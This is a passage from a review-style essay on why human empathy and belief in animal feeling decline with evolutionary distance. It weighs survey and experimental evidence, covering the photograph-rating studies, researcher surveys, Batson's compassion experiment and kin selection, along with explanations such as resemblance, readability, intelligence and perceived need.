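Children who show the gradient at primary school may have learned it from years of picture books, pets and zoo visits. Evidence from younger children is thin. Salon's *Babies feel an innate empathy towards dogs, study says* (2023) covers research by the anthropologist Rachna Reddy, who concluded that young children's tendency to recognize others' goals and help them extends to animals. An ability that appears early isn't necessarily innate, despite the headline, and a study of dogs can't show whether toddlers would respond less to a lizard. Marshall and colleagues say that claims about where human moral concern begins will need more research with infants.

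Dollion and colleagues offer two explanations for the steeper decline in older children. The first is that, over years of experience, children often guess correctly what people and other mammals feel and often fail with more distant animals, so the gap in their confidence between the two groups widens. The second is that children specialise in human signals. As they become expert at reading people, they respond more to human-like expressions and lose some sensitivity to others. Similarly, infants become better at processing human faces and worse at telling other primates apart during their first year. That change comes years before the ages Dollion and colleagues tested, so it supports the second explanation only by analogy.

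Both explanations predict a steeper gradient with age, so repeating the photograph test with more children wouldn't show which is right, but they make different predictions about accuracy. If experience is responsible, older children should recognise mammals' emotions better than younger children do, and those of frogs or fish no worse. If specialisation is responsible, accuracy should rise for humans and fall for animals that express themselves very differently. Dollion and colleagues cite several studies in which older children recognised animals' emotions better, which favours experience. But much of that work used dogs, whose emotions children can practise recognising. A better test would show children of different ages films of many species, with independent evidence of each animal's state, such as changes in stress hormones.

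Pet ownership made no difference, although one might expect it to if experience mattered. There was also no link with empathy for other children, which specialisation might be expected to produce. Neither result is strong evidence, because pet ownership and the questionnaire are only loose measures of the relevant experience and skill.

The results from autistic adults give some support to specialisation. Their gradient was weaker than other adults' and, apart from the human score, not detectably different from the children's. Dollion and colleagues suggest that most people develop an expertise in human signals, which steepens the gradient, and that this expertise develops differently in autism. Experience with animals doesn't explain the weaker gradient as easily, because autistic adults have presumably spent as many years around animals as other adults. But the reanalysis had only 1,889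 answers from autistic adults, so it could have missed a moderate difference between them and the children.

Dollion and colleagues propose testing autistic children next. Following the same autistic and non-autistic children for several years would be more informative. If both groups started with the same gradient and it steepened only in the non-autistic children, specialisation would be the better explanation. If the autistic children's gradient was already weaker at age five, the cause would have to be earlier in development.

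## Whether beliefs about animal feeling follow the same pattern

The photograph tests did not measure whether people believe an animal can feel, so that belief could stay level across species while empathy falls with evolutionary distance. Most surveys suggest that the belief also falls, though less regularly.

### Surveys of the public

Timothy Eddy, Gordon Gallup and Daniel Povinelli ran one of the first such surveys in 1993. The more similar to humans their participants considered an animal, the more complex a mind they credited it with. Affection also mattered, and the researchers gave dogs and cats as examples. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Animal Interactions*, a later critique, objects that such questionnaires measure a culture's ideas about animals, which may have little to do with how people respond to an animal in front of them. The objection applies equally to later surveys.

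Rucinque, Souza and Molento (2017), in *Perception of Fish Sentience, Welfare and Humane Slaughter by Highly Educated Citizens*, asked 782 people in Bogotá and Curitiba how capable eleven beings are of feeling emotions. The beings included a human baby, dogs, cattle, rats, chickens, fish, butterflies and cockroaches. Respondents gave lower ratings to more distant relatives of humans, but their ratings of the baby, the other mammals and the birds did not differ significantly. About 95% of the respondents had at least started university and half were 25 or younger, so the results are weak evidence about either city as a whole.

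Their answers about fish also depended on the question. In Bogotá 79.7% agreed that fish can feel emotions such as fear and joy and can also suffer, and in Curitiba 71.8% did. Yet more than 92% in each city said that fish suffer when taken out of the water. So at least 14% of the Bogotá respondents and 21% of those in Curitiba must have said this without agreeing with the general statement. Some may have rejected the general statement because it included joy, like the woman who was sure that fish feel fear, suffering and pain but not sure that they feel joy.

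Biomedical students showed a steeper decline. In *Exploring Compassion towards Laboratory Animals*, Fitzpatrick, Romanò and Menzies (2023) surveyed 63 students in Britain and 55 in China, and defined consciousness for them as the ability to have subjective experiences. 86% were certain or fairly sure that they themselves were conscious, 73% that other humans were, 61% that rats were and 32% that fruit flies were. Confidence dropped about as much between the student and other people as between other people and rats. Since no evolutionary distance separates a student from other people, some of the decline is probably ordinary doubt about other minds. That only 86% were sure of their own consciousness also suggests that about one student in seven was confused by the question.

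Philosophers don't rank beings strictly by relatedness either. The 2020 PhilPapers survey had 1,785 respondents, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, though not all answered every question. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) lists the shares who considered various beings conscious: 95% for adult humans, 89% for cats, 84% for newborn babies, 65% for fish, 35% for flies, 24% for worms and 7% for plants. Cats ranked above human babies, presumably because they show more behavior that suggests a mind.

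### Surveys of people who work with animals

Animal behaviour researchers know far more about animals than most people do, so their beliefs might depend less on resemblance to humans. In *Animal emotions and consciousness*, Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) asked 100 of these researchers how many members of each animal group have emotions that shape their behaviour, and how confident they were in each answer. Nearly half were graduate students, and all had chosen to take part.

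| Animal group | Researchers who attributed emotions to most or all members | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | Same share among confident researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human primates | 98% | 4.5 | not given |
| Other mammals | 89% | 4.2 | 96% |
| Birds | 78% | 3.7 | 95% |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 72% | 3.2 | 95% |
| Fish | 53% | 2.9 | 81% |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 2.8 | 85% |
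| Insects | 25% | 2.5 | 45% |
| Other invertebrates | 21% | 2.4 | 38% |

Scores for consciousness, which the survey defined as self-awareness, followed a similar order but were lower. Zipple and colleagues describe octopuses and their relatives as the only exception to the decline. Birds are arguably another. They belong to the same clade as reptiles, so they are exactly as distant from humans, but they scored far higher than the combined group of reptiles and amphibians.

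Ratings of single species show more of these irregularities. *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* (Yakhlef, Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2025) reports how 87 conservation workers scored species from 1 (no consciousness) to 7 (consciousness comparable to that of humans). The raven averaged 5.7, the house sparrow 4.1 and the ball python 3.3, although all three are equally distant from humans. That spread is wider than the gap between the chimpanzee (6.6) and the rat (4.9). The octopus scored 5.5, the same as the wolf, while the honeybee, which is no more distant from humans than the octopus, scored 3.3. The raters seem to have judged species largely by their reputation for intelligence, and a scale with humans at the top probably encouraged this.

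### Countries, religions and experience

*Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* (Amici, Gomez-Melara and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest apparent counterevidence. Amici and colleagues asked 741 adults in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Spain the same questions about monkeys and about "other animals". For emotions, participants gave monkeys 0.87 out of 1 and other animals 0.86, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter much. For consciousness, the scores were 0.76 and 0.73.

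This is weaker evidence against a decline than it looks. "Other animals" could mean anything from dogs to worms, and most participants probably thought of familiar mammals. People in Bogotá and Curitiba also rated mammals and birds as about equally capable of feeling, but rated cockroaches much lower.

In the study by Amici and colleagues, only Christians and people without a religion attributed more consciousness to monkeys than to other animals. Muslims attributed the least consciousness to animals overall, while Buddhists, Hindus and followers of smaller religions attributed the most. Amici and colleagues urge extreme caution about these comparisons. The sample contained just 21 Buddhists and Hindus, and all 260 Muslims lived in Indonesia or Malaysia, so the effect of religion is hard to separate from that of country.

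Experience with animals changed beliefs about them in ways that evolutionary distance can't explain. People who kept pets, visited zoos or knew animals from films attributed more emotion and consciousness to animals generally. People who often met monkeys where they lived were more inclined to think monkeys deceive others and know good from evil, but less inclined to think they feel pain. The researchers suspect that conflict is responsible, since monkeys raid crops, and farmers may find it easier to drive off an animal if they believe it feels no pain.

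Pet owners' reports of grief in their animals don't follow relatedness either. *On the nature of grief*, a review, describes a survey of 907 British owners, who reported grief in 49% of dogs, 46% of birds, 43% of rats, 25% of rabbits and 23% of hamsters. Rats, rabbits and hamsters are closer relatives of humans than dogs are, and birds are much more distant than any of these mammals. But owners can see grief only in a pet that has lost a companion, and hamsters usually live alone.

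The widest cross-cultural study can't test whether these beliefs decline with evolutionary distance, because it asked about "animals" as a whole. In *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities. Participants generally said that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every country they denied that animals' thoughts are like those of humans. They agreed less about whether animals' feelings are like those of humans. Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Human Beliefs About Animal Minds*, reports that belief in animals' thoughts and feelings rose with age, contrary to the researchers' prediction. If so, growing doubt that animals have minds probably doesn't explain why the empathy gradient is steeper in older children.

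### Whether the decline is a bias

Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, argue that people underestimate many animals because they look for language, reasoning and self-reflection, and discount evidence from an animal's senses, emotions and nervous system. This would make the decline a bias only if people attribute less feeling to more distant animals, the evidence of feeling does not weaken to the same extent, and the signs people rely on instead are a poor guide to feeling.

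The surveys support the claim that people attribute less feeling to animals as evolutionary distance grows, at least between mammals and insects. A serious objection to the rest of the argument is that relatedness is itself evidence of feeling. Nobody observes another person's feelings directly. In LSE's *Why is animal consciousness controversial* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch treats belief in other people's minds as an inference to the best explanation of their behaviour. The same reasoning extends to animals, but less securely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that an argument from analogy is only as strong as the similarity between humans and the species in question.

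Humans' close relatives resemble us in the respects that seem to matter, because they inherited much of the same nervous system. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal discuss the possibility that people recognise mental states in other species partly because they share behaviour and brain mechanisms with them, whether inherited from a common ancestor or evolved separately. On that view, the attribution has some basis. Some people also seem to reason explicitly from ancestry. An early survey in *Animal Awareness. Current Perceptions and Historical Perspective* found that people who accepted evolution were more inclined to believe in both emotional and intellectual continuity between humans and animals.

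A simple model shows how ancestry alone could justify a decline. Suppose that feeling evolved once, on the line that leads to humans, and that no species has lost it since. A species then has feeling only if its line split from the human line after feeling appeared. If A is the unknown age of feeling and T is the species' divergence time, then:

P(the species feels) = P(A > T)

This probability can't rise as T grows. Someone who knew only the animals' family tree would therefore be right to be more confident that a chimpanzee has feelings than that a lamprey does. The model leaves out the possibility that feeling evolved more than once, as it may have in the octopus.

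Ancestry, however, should set only the starting estimate of whether an animal feels. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that ancestry gives a mammal a 90% chance of feeling and an invertebrate 20%, and both then behave in a way that is ten times as likely in an animal that feels. The mammal's probability rises to 99% and the invertebrate's to 71%, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to 28. A decline in belief with evolutionary distance is therefore suspicious if it stays steep after good evidence has come in, or if it separates animals with the same ancestry and the same evidence.

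This distinction weakens one of the best-known findings about researchers. In the survey by Zipple and colleagues, 81% said that closeness to humans was not at all necessary for an animal to have emotions, yet 68% said that it had been at least somewhat important to their answers. These answers are consistent, because closeness to humans can be evidence of emotions without being necessary for them, just as smoke is evidence of fire even though fire can burn without it. Zipple and colleagues, however, treat such pairs of answers as logically at odds and as signs of bias.

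Facial expressions are harder to defend as a basis for judging whether an animal has emotions. Only 9% of the researchers thought them at all necessary for emotion, but 51% said they had influenced their answers. An expressive face may be some evidence of feeling, but the lack of one is little evidence against it, since an animal such as a trout can't frown even if it is distressed. Domestication, which influenced a quarter of the researchers, is similarly hard to defend.

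Researchers' handling of uncertainty is also questionable. When ancestry and behaviour provide little evidence, they should say so, but according to Zipple and colleagues, they tended to assume that emotions were absent when they were unsure. One researcher who denied consciousness to all non-human animals explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess", although answering "none" is also a guess. Across the eight animal groups, average confidence almost perfectly predicted how often researchers attributed emotions, but both fall with evolutionary distance, so the correlation can't show which caused the other. The confident researchers aren't necessarily better informed, since it is easier to be sure that an animal has emotions than that it has none. Very few respondents were confident that any group lacked emotions, so the low figures for insects mostly reflect doubt rather than firm disbelief.

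Ordinary rating scales can't show whether people underestimate what animals feel, because nobody knows the right rating. *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals* (Jaeger, Leach and Zipple, 2025) set out to compare 444 Americans with the 100 researchers. Comparing the public with experts helps only a little, because the two groups could agree if both share a bias.

In *Changing minds about minds*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested how people revise their beliefs. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how certain they were that pigs have a capacity such as empathy. They then received a hint that pigs do or do not have it, knowing that each hint had a two-in-three chance of being correct, and gave a new rating. Someone who starts at 60 has odds of 60 to 40. A positive hint is twice as likely if pigs have the capacity as if they don't, so the odds should double to 120 to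 40, which is 75%.

In five studies with 2,417 participants, people changed their beliefs too little after hints that animals have a capacity and too much after hints that they lack it. The effect was weaker when the hints were about humans, so general caution can't explain all of it. This is the best evidence of real bias, but most of it concerns pigs, and many of the capacities were intellectual, such as planning and tool use. To find out whether bias contributes to the decline with evolutionary distance, researchers would need to repeat the task with, say, chimpanzees, trout and beetles, and see whether people resist positive hints more for animals more distantly related to us.

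### Pigs, fish and octopuses

Pigs and dogs are equally distant from humans in evolutionary terms, so ancestry gives no reason to believe more in the feelings of one than of the other. Chiarella and colleagues describe the two as having comparable emotional and social capacities, yet report that people recognise dogs as sentient much more readily. This is the clearest case of belief departing from evidence, probably in part because people eat pigs. Since the two species are equally distant from humans, the difference is not evidence against a decline with evolutionary distance.

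Fish are a fairer test. They share a more distant ancestor with humans than pigs do, so some extra doubt is reasonable to begin with. Evidence that fish learn to avoid harmful things and make motivational trade-offs counts against that doubt. In such a trade-off, a fish weighs an unpleasant experience against a reward, whereas a simple reflex wouldn't vary with what the animal stood to gain. Rucinque and colleagues also cite long-term memory, tool use, susceptibility to optical illusions, and rainbow fish that learned to associate a sound with food in 14 trials, where rats needed about 40. These abilities show that fish have more complex minds than many people suppose, but quick learning is not in itself a sign of feeling.

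Scientists have become more open to the idea that fish have feelings. Birch (2025) writes that the idea of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates is less controversial in science than it once was, and cites the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which 536 scientists and philosophers signed. But people who sign declarations aren't a random sample, and only 53% of the surveyed behaviour researchers attributed emotions to most fish. Fishes' evolutionary distance from humans justifies some of that hesitation. However, many of the researchers were unsure, and unsure researchers tended to answer no, so the figure is probably lower than the evidence warrants.

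Evolutionary relatedness gives much less reason to think that octopuses have feelings. They are as distant from humans as cockroaches are, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a small, simple animal, so the octopus's large brain evolved separately. The evidence for octopus feelings therefore has to be almost entirely behavioural. Chiarella and colleagues point to problem-solving and play, and above all to experiments in which octopuses learned from harmful stimuli and sought out pain relief. Seeking relief is stronger evidence than pulling an arm away, because an animal that merely reacted to damage would have no reason to want a painkiller.

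Chiarella and colleagues present the octopus as an animal that people underrate, which may be true of the general public, but people who work with animals rate it highly. Among the behaviour researchers, 72% attributed emotions to most octopuses and their relatives, compared with 25% for insects. These researchers evidently can, and should, set evolutionary distance aside when an animal's behaviour is impressive enough.

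It is less clear that the researchers did so for the right reasons. They rated octopuses above fish, even though fish are more closely related to humans and there is good behavioural evidence that they have feelings too. Only 2% of the researchers studied octopuses or their relatives, and Zipple and colleagues suggest that books and films such as *My Octopus Teacher* may have left a lasting impression. Octopuses opening jars are more entertaining to watch than trout avoiding electric shocks, but the trout's behaviour is more directly relevant to whether it can suffer.

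## Why closeness to humans might raise empathy

People can't perceive divergence time, so the empathy gradient must depend on something else that varies with it. An animal closely related to humans may look more human. People may also find it easier to share its feelings or to read its face, voice and movements, or they may see it as more intelligent or more in need of help. These explanations overlap, and much of the evidence fits several of them.

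### Visible resemblance

Miralles and colleagues favour the anthropomorphic stimuli hypothesis, which holds that people respond to the visible features an organism shares with humans. Human features such as a face lead people to sense what another person feels and often to want to help. Animals with some of these features evoke the same reactions, but more weakly. The features appeared one after another in the human lineage. A head and matching left and right sides came early, followed by four limbs, then fur, and grasping hands only with the primates. Species that split from this lineage more recently share more of these features, so the reactions should weaken gradually as divergence time grows.

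If this is right, equally distant species should score differently when they look different. The cuttlefish, the scallop and the spider all have the same divergence time from humans, so ancestry alone would give them the same score. A cuttlefish has large eyes and an obvious head, and a spider has legs and a recognisable front, but a scallop is hard to tell from an empty shell. In the 2019 survey, the scallop did score very low, level with jellyfish and plants.

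Tunicates are a better test, because ancestry and appearance predict opposite results. They are more closely related to humans than cuttlefish or spiders, yet an adult tunicate is a sac with no visible head or face. Raters scored tunicates as low as the scallop. This is good evidence that ancestry has little effect of its own, but much weaker evidence for the anthropomorphic stimuli hypothesis. A tunicate also has no expression to read, doesn't look clever and gives no sign of needing anything, so every other explanation predicts a low score too.

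The hypothesis is also vague about which features count. Miralles and colleagues refer to features that people intuitively perceive as homologous to human ones, meaning inherited from a shared ancestor. Cuttlefish and human eyes look alike but evolved separately. Raters have no way of knowing that, so presumably any resemblance should count. Even then, it is unclear whether the hypothesis predicts more empathy for a cuttlefish than for a spider. The cuttlefish has two big eyes, but its arms grow out of its head, while the spider has jointed legs and usually eight eyes. Miralles and colleagues did not count the features each species shares with humans. A direct test would be to have independent judges rate how human the animal in each photograph looks, and then to check whether divergence time still predicts the scores among species rated equally human.

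Autistic adults' answers fit the hypothesis less well than Miralles and colleagues suggested in 2022. The researchers reasoned that people process a human-like animal partly as they would a human, so a difficulty with humans should extend to the animals most like humans. But the autistic group's scores for apes were barely lower than other adults', and in the general sample the orangutan scored higher than humans, which also doesn't fit the hypothesis well.

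### Sharing another's state

Preston and de Waal (2002), in *Empathy*, proposed the perception-action model, in which perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representation of that state. When someone sees a dog yelp and pull back its paw, for example, the sight activates some of the brain activity that would accompany an injury to the person's own hand, and this triggers bodily responses such as sweating or wincing. *Facial expression in humans as a measure of empathy towards farm animals* describes the process as automatic and unconscious. The process should work best when the two bodies are alike, because the observer then has a matching representation to activate. People have hands like an ape's, for instance, but nothing that corresponds closely to a trout's gills.

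Preston and de Waal also wanted the model to explain why empathy is stronger toward familiar individuals. A short reply, *Similarity versus familiarity* (2003), objects that they confuse familiarity with similarity and suggests that there may be two kinds of empathy, one of them egocentric. De Waal later gave an example that supports the distinction, in a comment on *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) by the psychologist Batson. Mice become more sensitive to pain after seeing another mouse in pain, but only if they know that mouse. Since a stranger is just as similar as a cage mate, similarity alone is not enough to produce this effect, at least in mice.

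The difference between similarity and familiarity matters for the empathy gradient because similarity favours chimpanzees, while most people know dogs far better. In the Polish runaway-train experiment, both children and adults gave the dog more weight than the chimpanzee, although choosing whom to save is a poor measure of shared feeling. Leaving domestic animals out of the photograph tests reduced the influence of familiarity but didn't remove it, since a European rater will have seen many more foxes than tunicates.

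The model may also explain too much. According to *Facial expression in humans as a measure of empathy towards farm animals*, an animal or even something as broad as the earth can set off the process. It is hard to see which of the observer's own states would match a state of the earth, and evidence could hardly count against a model that allows for this. The claim about similarity is easier to refute because, if it is true, people's bodily responses to suffering animals should weaken as the animals become less like humans.

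### Bodily responses to suffering animals

The best-known test is Westbury and Neumann's 2008 experiment, which used films of suffering. *Mirroring the emotions of others by autonomic system* (Vanutelli, Venturella and colleagues, 2017) reports that the victims were humans, other primates, four-legged mammals or birds. Responses rose steadily from birds to humans, as Westbury and Neumann had predicted.

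People may simply have found the films of primates more gripping, which would also have raised their skin conductance. A later experiment, *Empathy-Related Ratings to Still Images of Human and Nonhuman Animal Groups*, gives some reason to suspect this. The 86 people who rated its pictures reported more empathy for species more closely related to humans, but their ratings of interest and arousal followed the same pattern. These were ratings rather than bodily measurements, so they don't show what caused the sweating in 2008.

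Prguda and Neumann (2014) is harder to interpret because later researchers disagree about what it found. Participants saw pictures of humans, wild primates, other mammals and birds in danger, including both young and adults of each. According to Vanutelli and colleagues, the human scenes produced stronger bodily responses and higher empathy ratings, especially when they showed infants, but the effect did not extend to animals. That would be a gap between humans and all other animals, with no gradient among the animals. Miralles and colleagues, however, cite the same paper as evidence that people feel more empathy for vertebrates closely related to humans and for young mammals. Both descriptions could be partly right if bodily responses and ratings gave different results. Until that is settled, it is safer not to count the experiment as a replication of the 2008 result.

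Vanutelli and colleagues found no overall difference between children's physiological responses to pictures of humans and to pictures that included animals. They measured the heart rate and skin conductance of 30 children aged 3 to 11 as they looked at 48 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures. Half showed two children together, and half showed a child with a dog or cat. Skin conductance didn't differ reliably between any of the conditions. Heart rate averaged 84.9 beats per minute for unpleasant scenes between children and 82.2 for neutral ones, but this difference appeared only in the 15 girls. Heart rate showed no such difference for the pictures with animals.

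Vanutelli and colleagues suggest that similarity may come to matter more as children grow up, which would fit the steeper gradient in older children. But every picture included a child, so even the animal pictures showed the children someone similar to themselves. With so few participants and only two species, both common pets, the experiment provides little evidence for or against the gradient.

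### Faces, voices and movement

On this explanation, empathy depends on whether an observer can work out an animal's state from what it does. Looking like a human is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Horses, for example, signal with their ears, which humans can't do, but Ragusa notes that riders learn to interpret these signals.

Ragusa's 2025 review explains readability through predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects its errors. People have spent their lives predicting other people, so they expect certain facial movements, sounds and ways of walking. Mammals have much the same facial muscles as humans and meet many of these expectations, so observers can infer their states quickly and confidently. Ragusa argues that this makes empathy easier. A snake has a nearly immobile face and moves in an unfamiliar way, so observers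 keep predicting wrongly and remain unsure what the snake feels. Ragusa combines this process with the effects of domestication, hormones and culture, and concludes that people find it easier to care about animals they can read.

One prediction is that the gradient should be weaker when people can't see an animal move. Still photographs were enough to produce a steep decline, so seeing movement isn't necessary, though raters may have remembered how foxes and monkeys behave. Comparing silent films with stills taken from them would show how much movement adds. People are sensitive to movement from the start. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal cite an experiment in which two-day-old babies preferred moving dots that traced an animal's motion to other moving dots. But a preference for living movement wouldn't obviously favor mammals over lizards.

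Ragusa says that mammals' vocal tracts produce sounds in frequency ranges familiar to humans, so listeners should also be better at judging from sound alone whether a monkey is distressed than whether a frog is. This may not be true, because agitation probably makes the calls of many species louder, faster or higher, and a listener could recognise that even in a voice unlike a human's. Dollion and colleagues report that people catch emotions from animals they hear as well as from those they see. To support Ragusa's claim, however, this effect would also have to weaken with evolutionary distance, and no title in the review's reference list appears to describe a study of people listening to animal calls.

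Some of Ragusa's other empirical claims are no better supported. The brain-imaging papers on pain that Ragusa cites are about human pain, and one of them concerns racial bias, so they can't support the review's comparison of mammals with reptiles and insects. Ragusa also says that bodily responses to animal distress often scale with evolutionary closeness, but cites neither Westbury and Neumann nor Prguda and Neumann. Ragusa writes that computational models of shared features reproduce people's ratings of sentience, but names no such model and later lists building one as a goal for future research. The review is useful for seeing how the various explanations might fit together, but it isn't independent evidence that they are true.

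Ragusa cites research on oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. It found that mutual gazing between dogs and their owners raised oxytocin levels, and that giving dogs the hormone made them gaze more. This may help explain people's attachment to their own dogs, but it doesn't explain how raters respond to a photograph of an unfamiliar fox, since they have never exchanged gazes with it.

### Intelligence and neurons

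People may also feel more empathy for animals they consider intelligent. They might assume that an intelligent animal has a richer inner life, which gives people more to understand and the animal more to lose by dying. Close relatives of humans have a reputation for intelligence, so empathy based on intelligence would look like a response to evolutionary distance.

The commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum raises a related possibility, that the number of neurons in an animal's nervous system explains the moral value people give it. It presents no data on this and warns that neuron counts may be misleading. Raters could not see neurons in a photograph, so neuron count could affect their ratings only through the animal's appearance or what they had heard about its abilities. It is therefore an alternative to divergence time as a statistical predictor, but not to the psychological explanations.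 One analysis of the 47 animals in the 2019 survey could easily include both numbers, but they are likely to be correlated, so it might not show which mattered more.

Comparing species equally distant from humans is again more informative. If beliefs about intelligence affect empathy, people should empathize much more with cuttlefish than with scallops or spiders, and more with ravens than with sparrows. Conservation workers' ratings of consciousness follow this pattern, with the raven well above the sparrow and the octopus far above the honeybee. But those ratings measure belief in an animal's mind, not empathy. Cleverness could even make an animal harder to understand.

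Intelligence also can't explain all of the preference for human lives. In the story of the magical snowfall, adults still tended to save a clever person over an equally clever monkey. The best way to measure the effect of intelligence would be to show everyone the same photograph of an animal, such as a cuttlefish, and tell only half of them about its learning and problem-solving. Ragusa expects such information to raise concern for distant species. Because both groups would see the same animal, its ancestry and appearance couldn't explain a difference in their concern.

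### Need

Batson argues that compassion depends on seeing that someone is in need and valuing that individual's welfare for its own sake, rather than on similarity. On this account, compassion grew out of parental care, so people should feel it most for those who resemble a child, whether or not they also resemble the observer.

In a test of this published in 2005, Batson and three colleagues asked undergraduate women to read a draft newspaper article about a student volunteer who was helping Kayla do rehabilitation exercises after she severely broke her leg. The story was the same each time, except that Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, a five-year-old dog or a four-month-old puppy. The women then rated how similar Kayla was to themselves and how much compassion they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

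| Kayla | Mean compassion |
|---|---|
| Student | 4.25 |
| Child | 5.42 |
| Adult dog | 5.22 |
| Puppy | 4.84 |

The women considered the student the most similar to themselves, and the dog and puppy by far the least. Yet they felt significantly less compassion for the student than for any of the others. This is strong evidence that compassion doesn't simply follow similarity to oneself.

The evidence for parental care is weaker. A puppy should resemble a child more than a grown dog does, but it received less compassion than the grown dog. That difference may be due to chance, since Batson reports only the averages and not how much the answers varied. Another explanation for the student receiving less compassion is that the women saw her as less helpless. A student can understand why her leg hurts and arrange her own treatment, which neither a small child nor a dog can do. Prguda and Neumann's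 results, as Vanutelli and colleagues describe them, also count against a general response to the young, because only human infants produced a stronger reaction.

The women's concern for Kayla doesn't rule out an empathy gradient. Dogs are mammals and favourite pets, and a lizard with the same name might have received much less sympathy. The women also reported their concern, not how well they understood Kayla's feelings, so resemblance could still explain the empathy scores in the photograph tests.

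Some birds and reptiles look after themselves from hatching, while others depend on their parents. *Non-Mammalian Infants Requiring Parental Care Elicit Greater Human Caregiving Reactions* found that people respond more strongly to the dependent young. The researchers used images of birds such as megapodes, gulls and penguins, and of reptiles such as crocodiles. All birds and reptiles are equally distant from humans in evolutionary terms, so distance can't explain the difference. Appearance might, because the researchers also expected the dependent young to look cuter and more infant-like. They could separate the effects of dependence and appearance by telling people that an animal that looks helpless can manage on its own.

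Perceived need is a poor explanation for the overall gradient. The 2019 compassion question stated that both organisms were in danger of death, and all the photographs showed adults, so a chimpanzee needed rescue no more than a lamprey did. Raters still favoured closer relatives of humans. Perceived need probably does explain why people sometimes care more for a dog than for another adult human.

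### Why natural selection allows it

Helping another species is puzzling in evolutionary terms, because it uses time and food that could have gone to the helper's own family. Kin selection explains many cases of costly help within a species. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection can favour a gene for helping if:

r × B > C

C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene as the helper. It is 0.5 for full siblings, so natural selection can favor dying to save three siblings, since 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1.

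A chimpanzee's offspring never join the human population, so a human gene for rescuing chimpanzees becomes no more common among humans, however many chimpanzees survive because of it. For this purpose r is zero, and Hamilton's rule can't be satisfied if helping reduces the helper's own reproduction at all. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, but that doesn't raise r, because two unrelated humans share even more and r is zero between them too.

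Kin selection does not directly explain why people would empathize more with a chimpanzee than with a trout. Relatedness in Hamilton's sense halves with each generation and is negligible even among distant cousins, so both animals are equally unrelated to a human in this sense. Kin selection can favor helping an animal only indirectly, for example when keeping a goat alive feeds the helper's children.

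The simplest explanation is that empathy for animals is a by-product of empathy for other humans. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* describes it as a possible side effect, triggered when animals resemble people, especially infants. Miralles and colleagues compare it to birds and mammals adopting the young of another species, usually a fairly close relative. Cuckoos exploit this misdirected care by getting other birds to raise their chicks. Selection favors parental care because relatedness (r) between parent and child is 0.5, and a parent who sometimes responds to the wrong infant may do better than one who sometimes ignores the right one.

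De Waal accepts that empathy probably began with parental care, but argues that its extension to unrelated adults must have brought some survival advantage. Batson replies that the extension didn't need to bring an advantage, as long as there was no strong selection against it. He cites Sarah Hrdy's work on early humans, who helped to raise and feed each other's children. Once people were caring for children who weren't their own, caring for an orphaned animal was a smaller step.

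Alternatively, empathy for animals may itself have been useful. In *Could empathy for animals have been an adaptation*, Bradshaw and Paul (2023, the online date of an older article) suggest that it helped people hunt animals and later herd and domesticate them. They also raise the possibility that adolescent girls who cared well for young animals showed they would make good mothers. Miralles and colleagues add that compassion may have led people to feed injured or orphaned animals, which could have contributed to domestication.

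These benefits explain empathy better than compassion. A hunter gains from knowing what a deer will do next, but loses a meal if pity prevents the kill. Concern does help herders, since those who look after weak lambs end up with more sheep. But herding began late in human history and involved only a few species.

The order of species in the photograph tests fits the by-product account better. Raters gave some of their highest scores to great apes, as we would expect if empathy toward animals is a response to human features. Nobody has domesticated great apes, and most Europeans' ancestors never hunted them. If usefulness had shaped empathy, people should understand prey, predators and the wild relatives of livestock best.

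The two accounts are compatible, because a by-product can become useful later. Bradshaw and Paul themselves describe care for young animals as redirected care for human young. They also cite evidence that women of childbearing age are especially responsive to the features of human infants, and suggest that these women may therefore be less attracted to cute animals. If so, people distinguish best between babies and animals at the age when confusing them would do the most harm, which we would expect if caring for animals began as a mistake.

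## Pets, charismatic animals and hated animals

A species is an exception to the empathy gradient if it gets more or less empathy or compassion than its divergence time predicts. In the 2019 survey, the prediction is the height of the fitted curve at that divergence time, so the size of an exception is:

deviation = S − f(T)

S is the species' empathy or compassion score, T is its divergence time, and f is the curve fitted to all 52 scores. Every species deviates a little from the curve, because no smooth curve passes through all 52 points. Chance differences in which raters saw a species account for a deviation of only about 0.03, so a much larger one needs another explanation.

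The curve predicts the same score for dogs, cats, tigers, pigs, hyenas and bats, which are all equally distant from humans. Rats are more closely related to humans than any of these animals. Evolutionary distance therefore can't explain why most people like dogs better than bats, and it wrongly predicts that they like rats better than either.

### Pets

Miralles and colleagues left out domestic animals, but dogs would probably receive much more empathy than their evolutionary distance from humans predicts. In the Polish runaway-train experiment, people gave more weight to a dog than to a chimpanzee. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, adults and children rated animal faces more positively than human ones, rating dogs highest and cats second.

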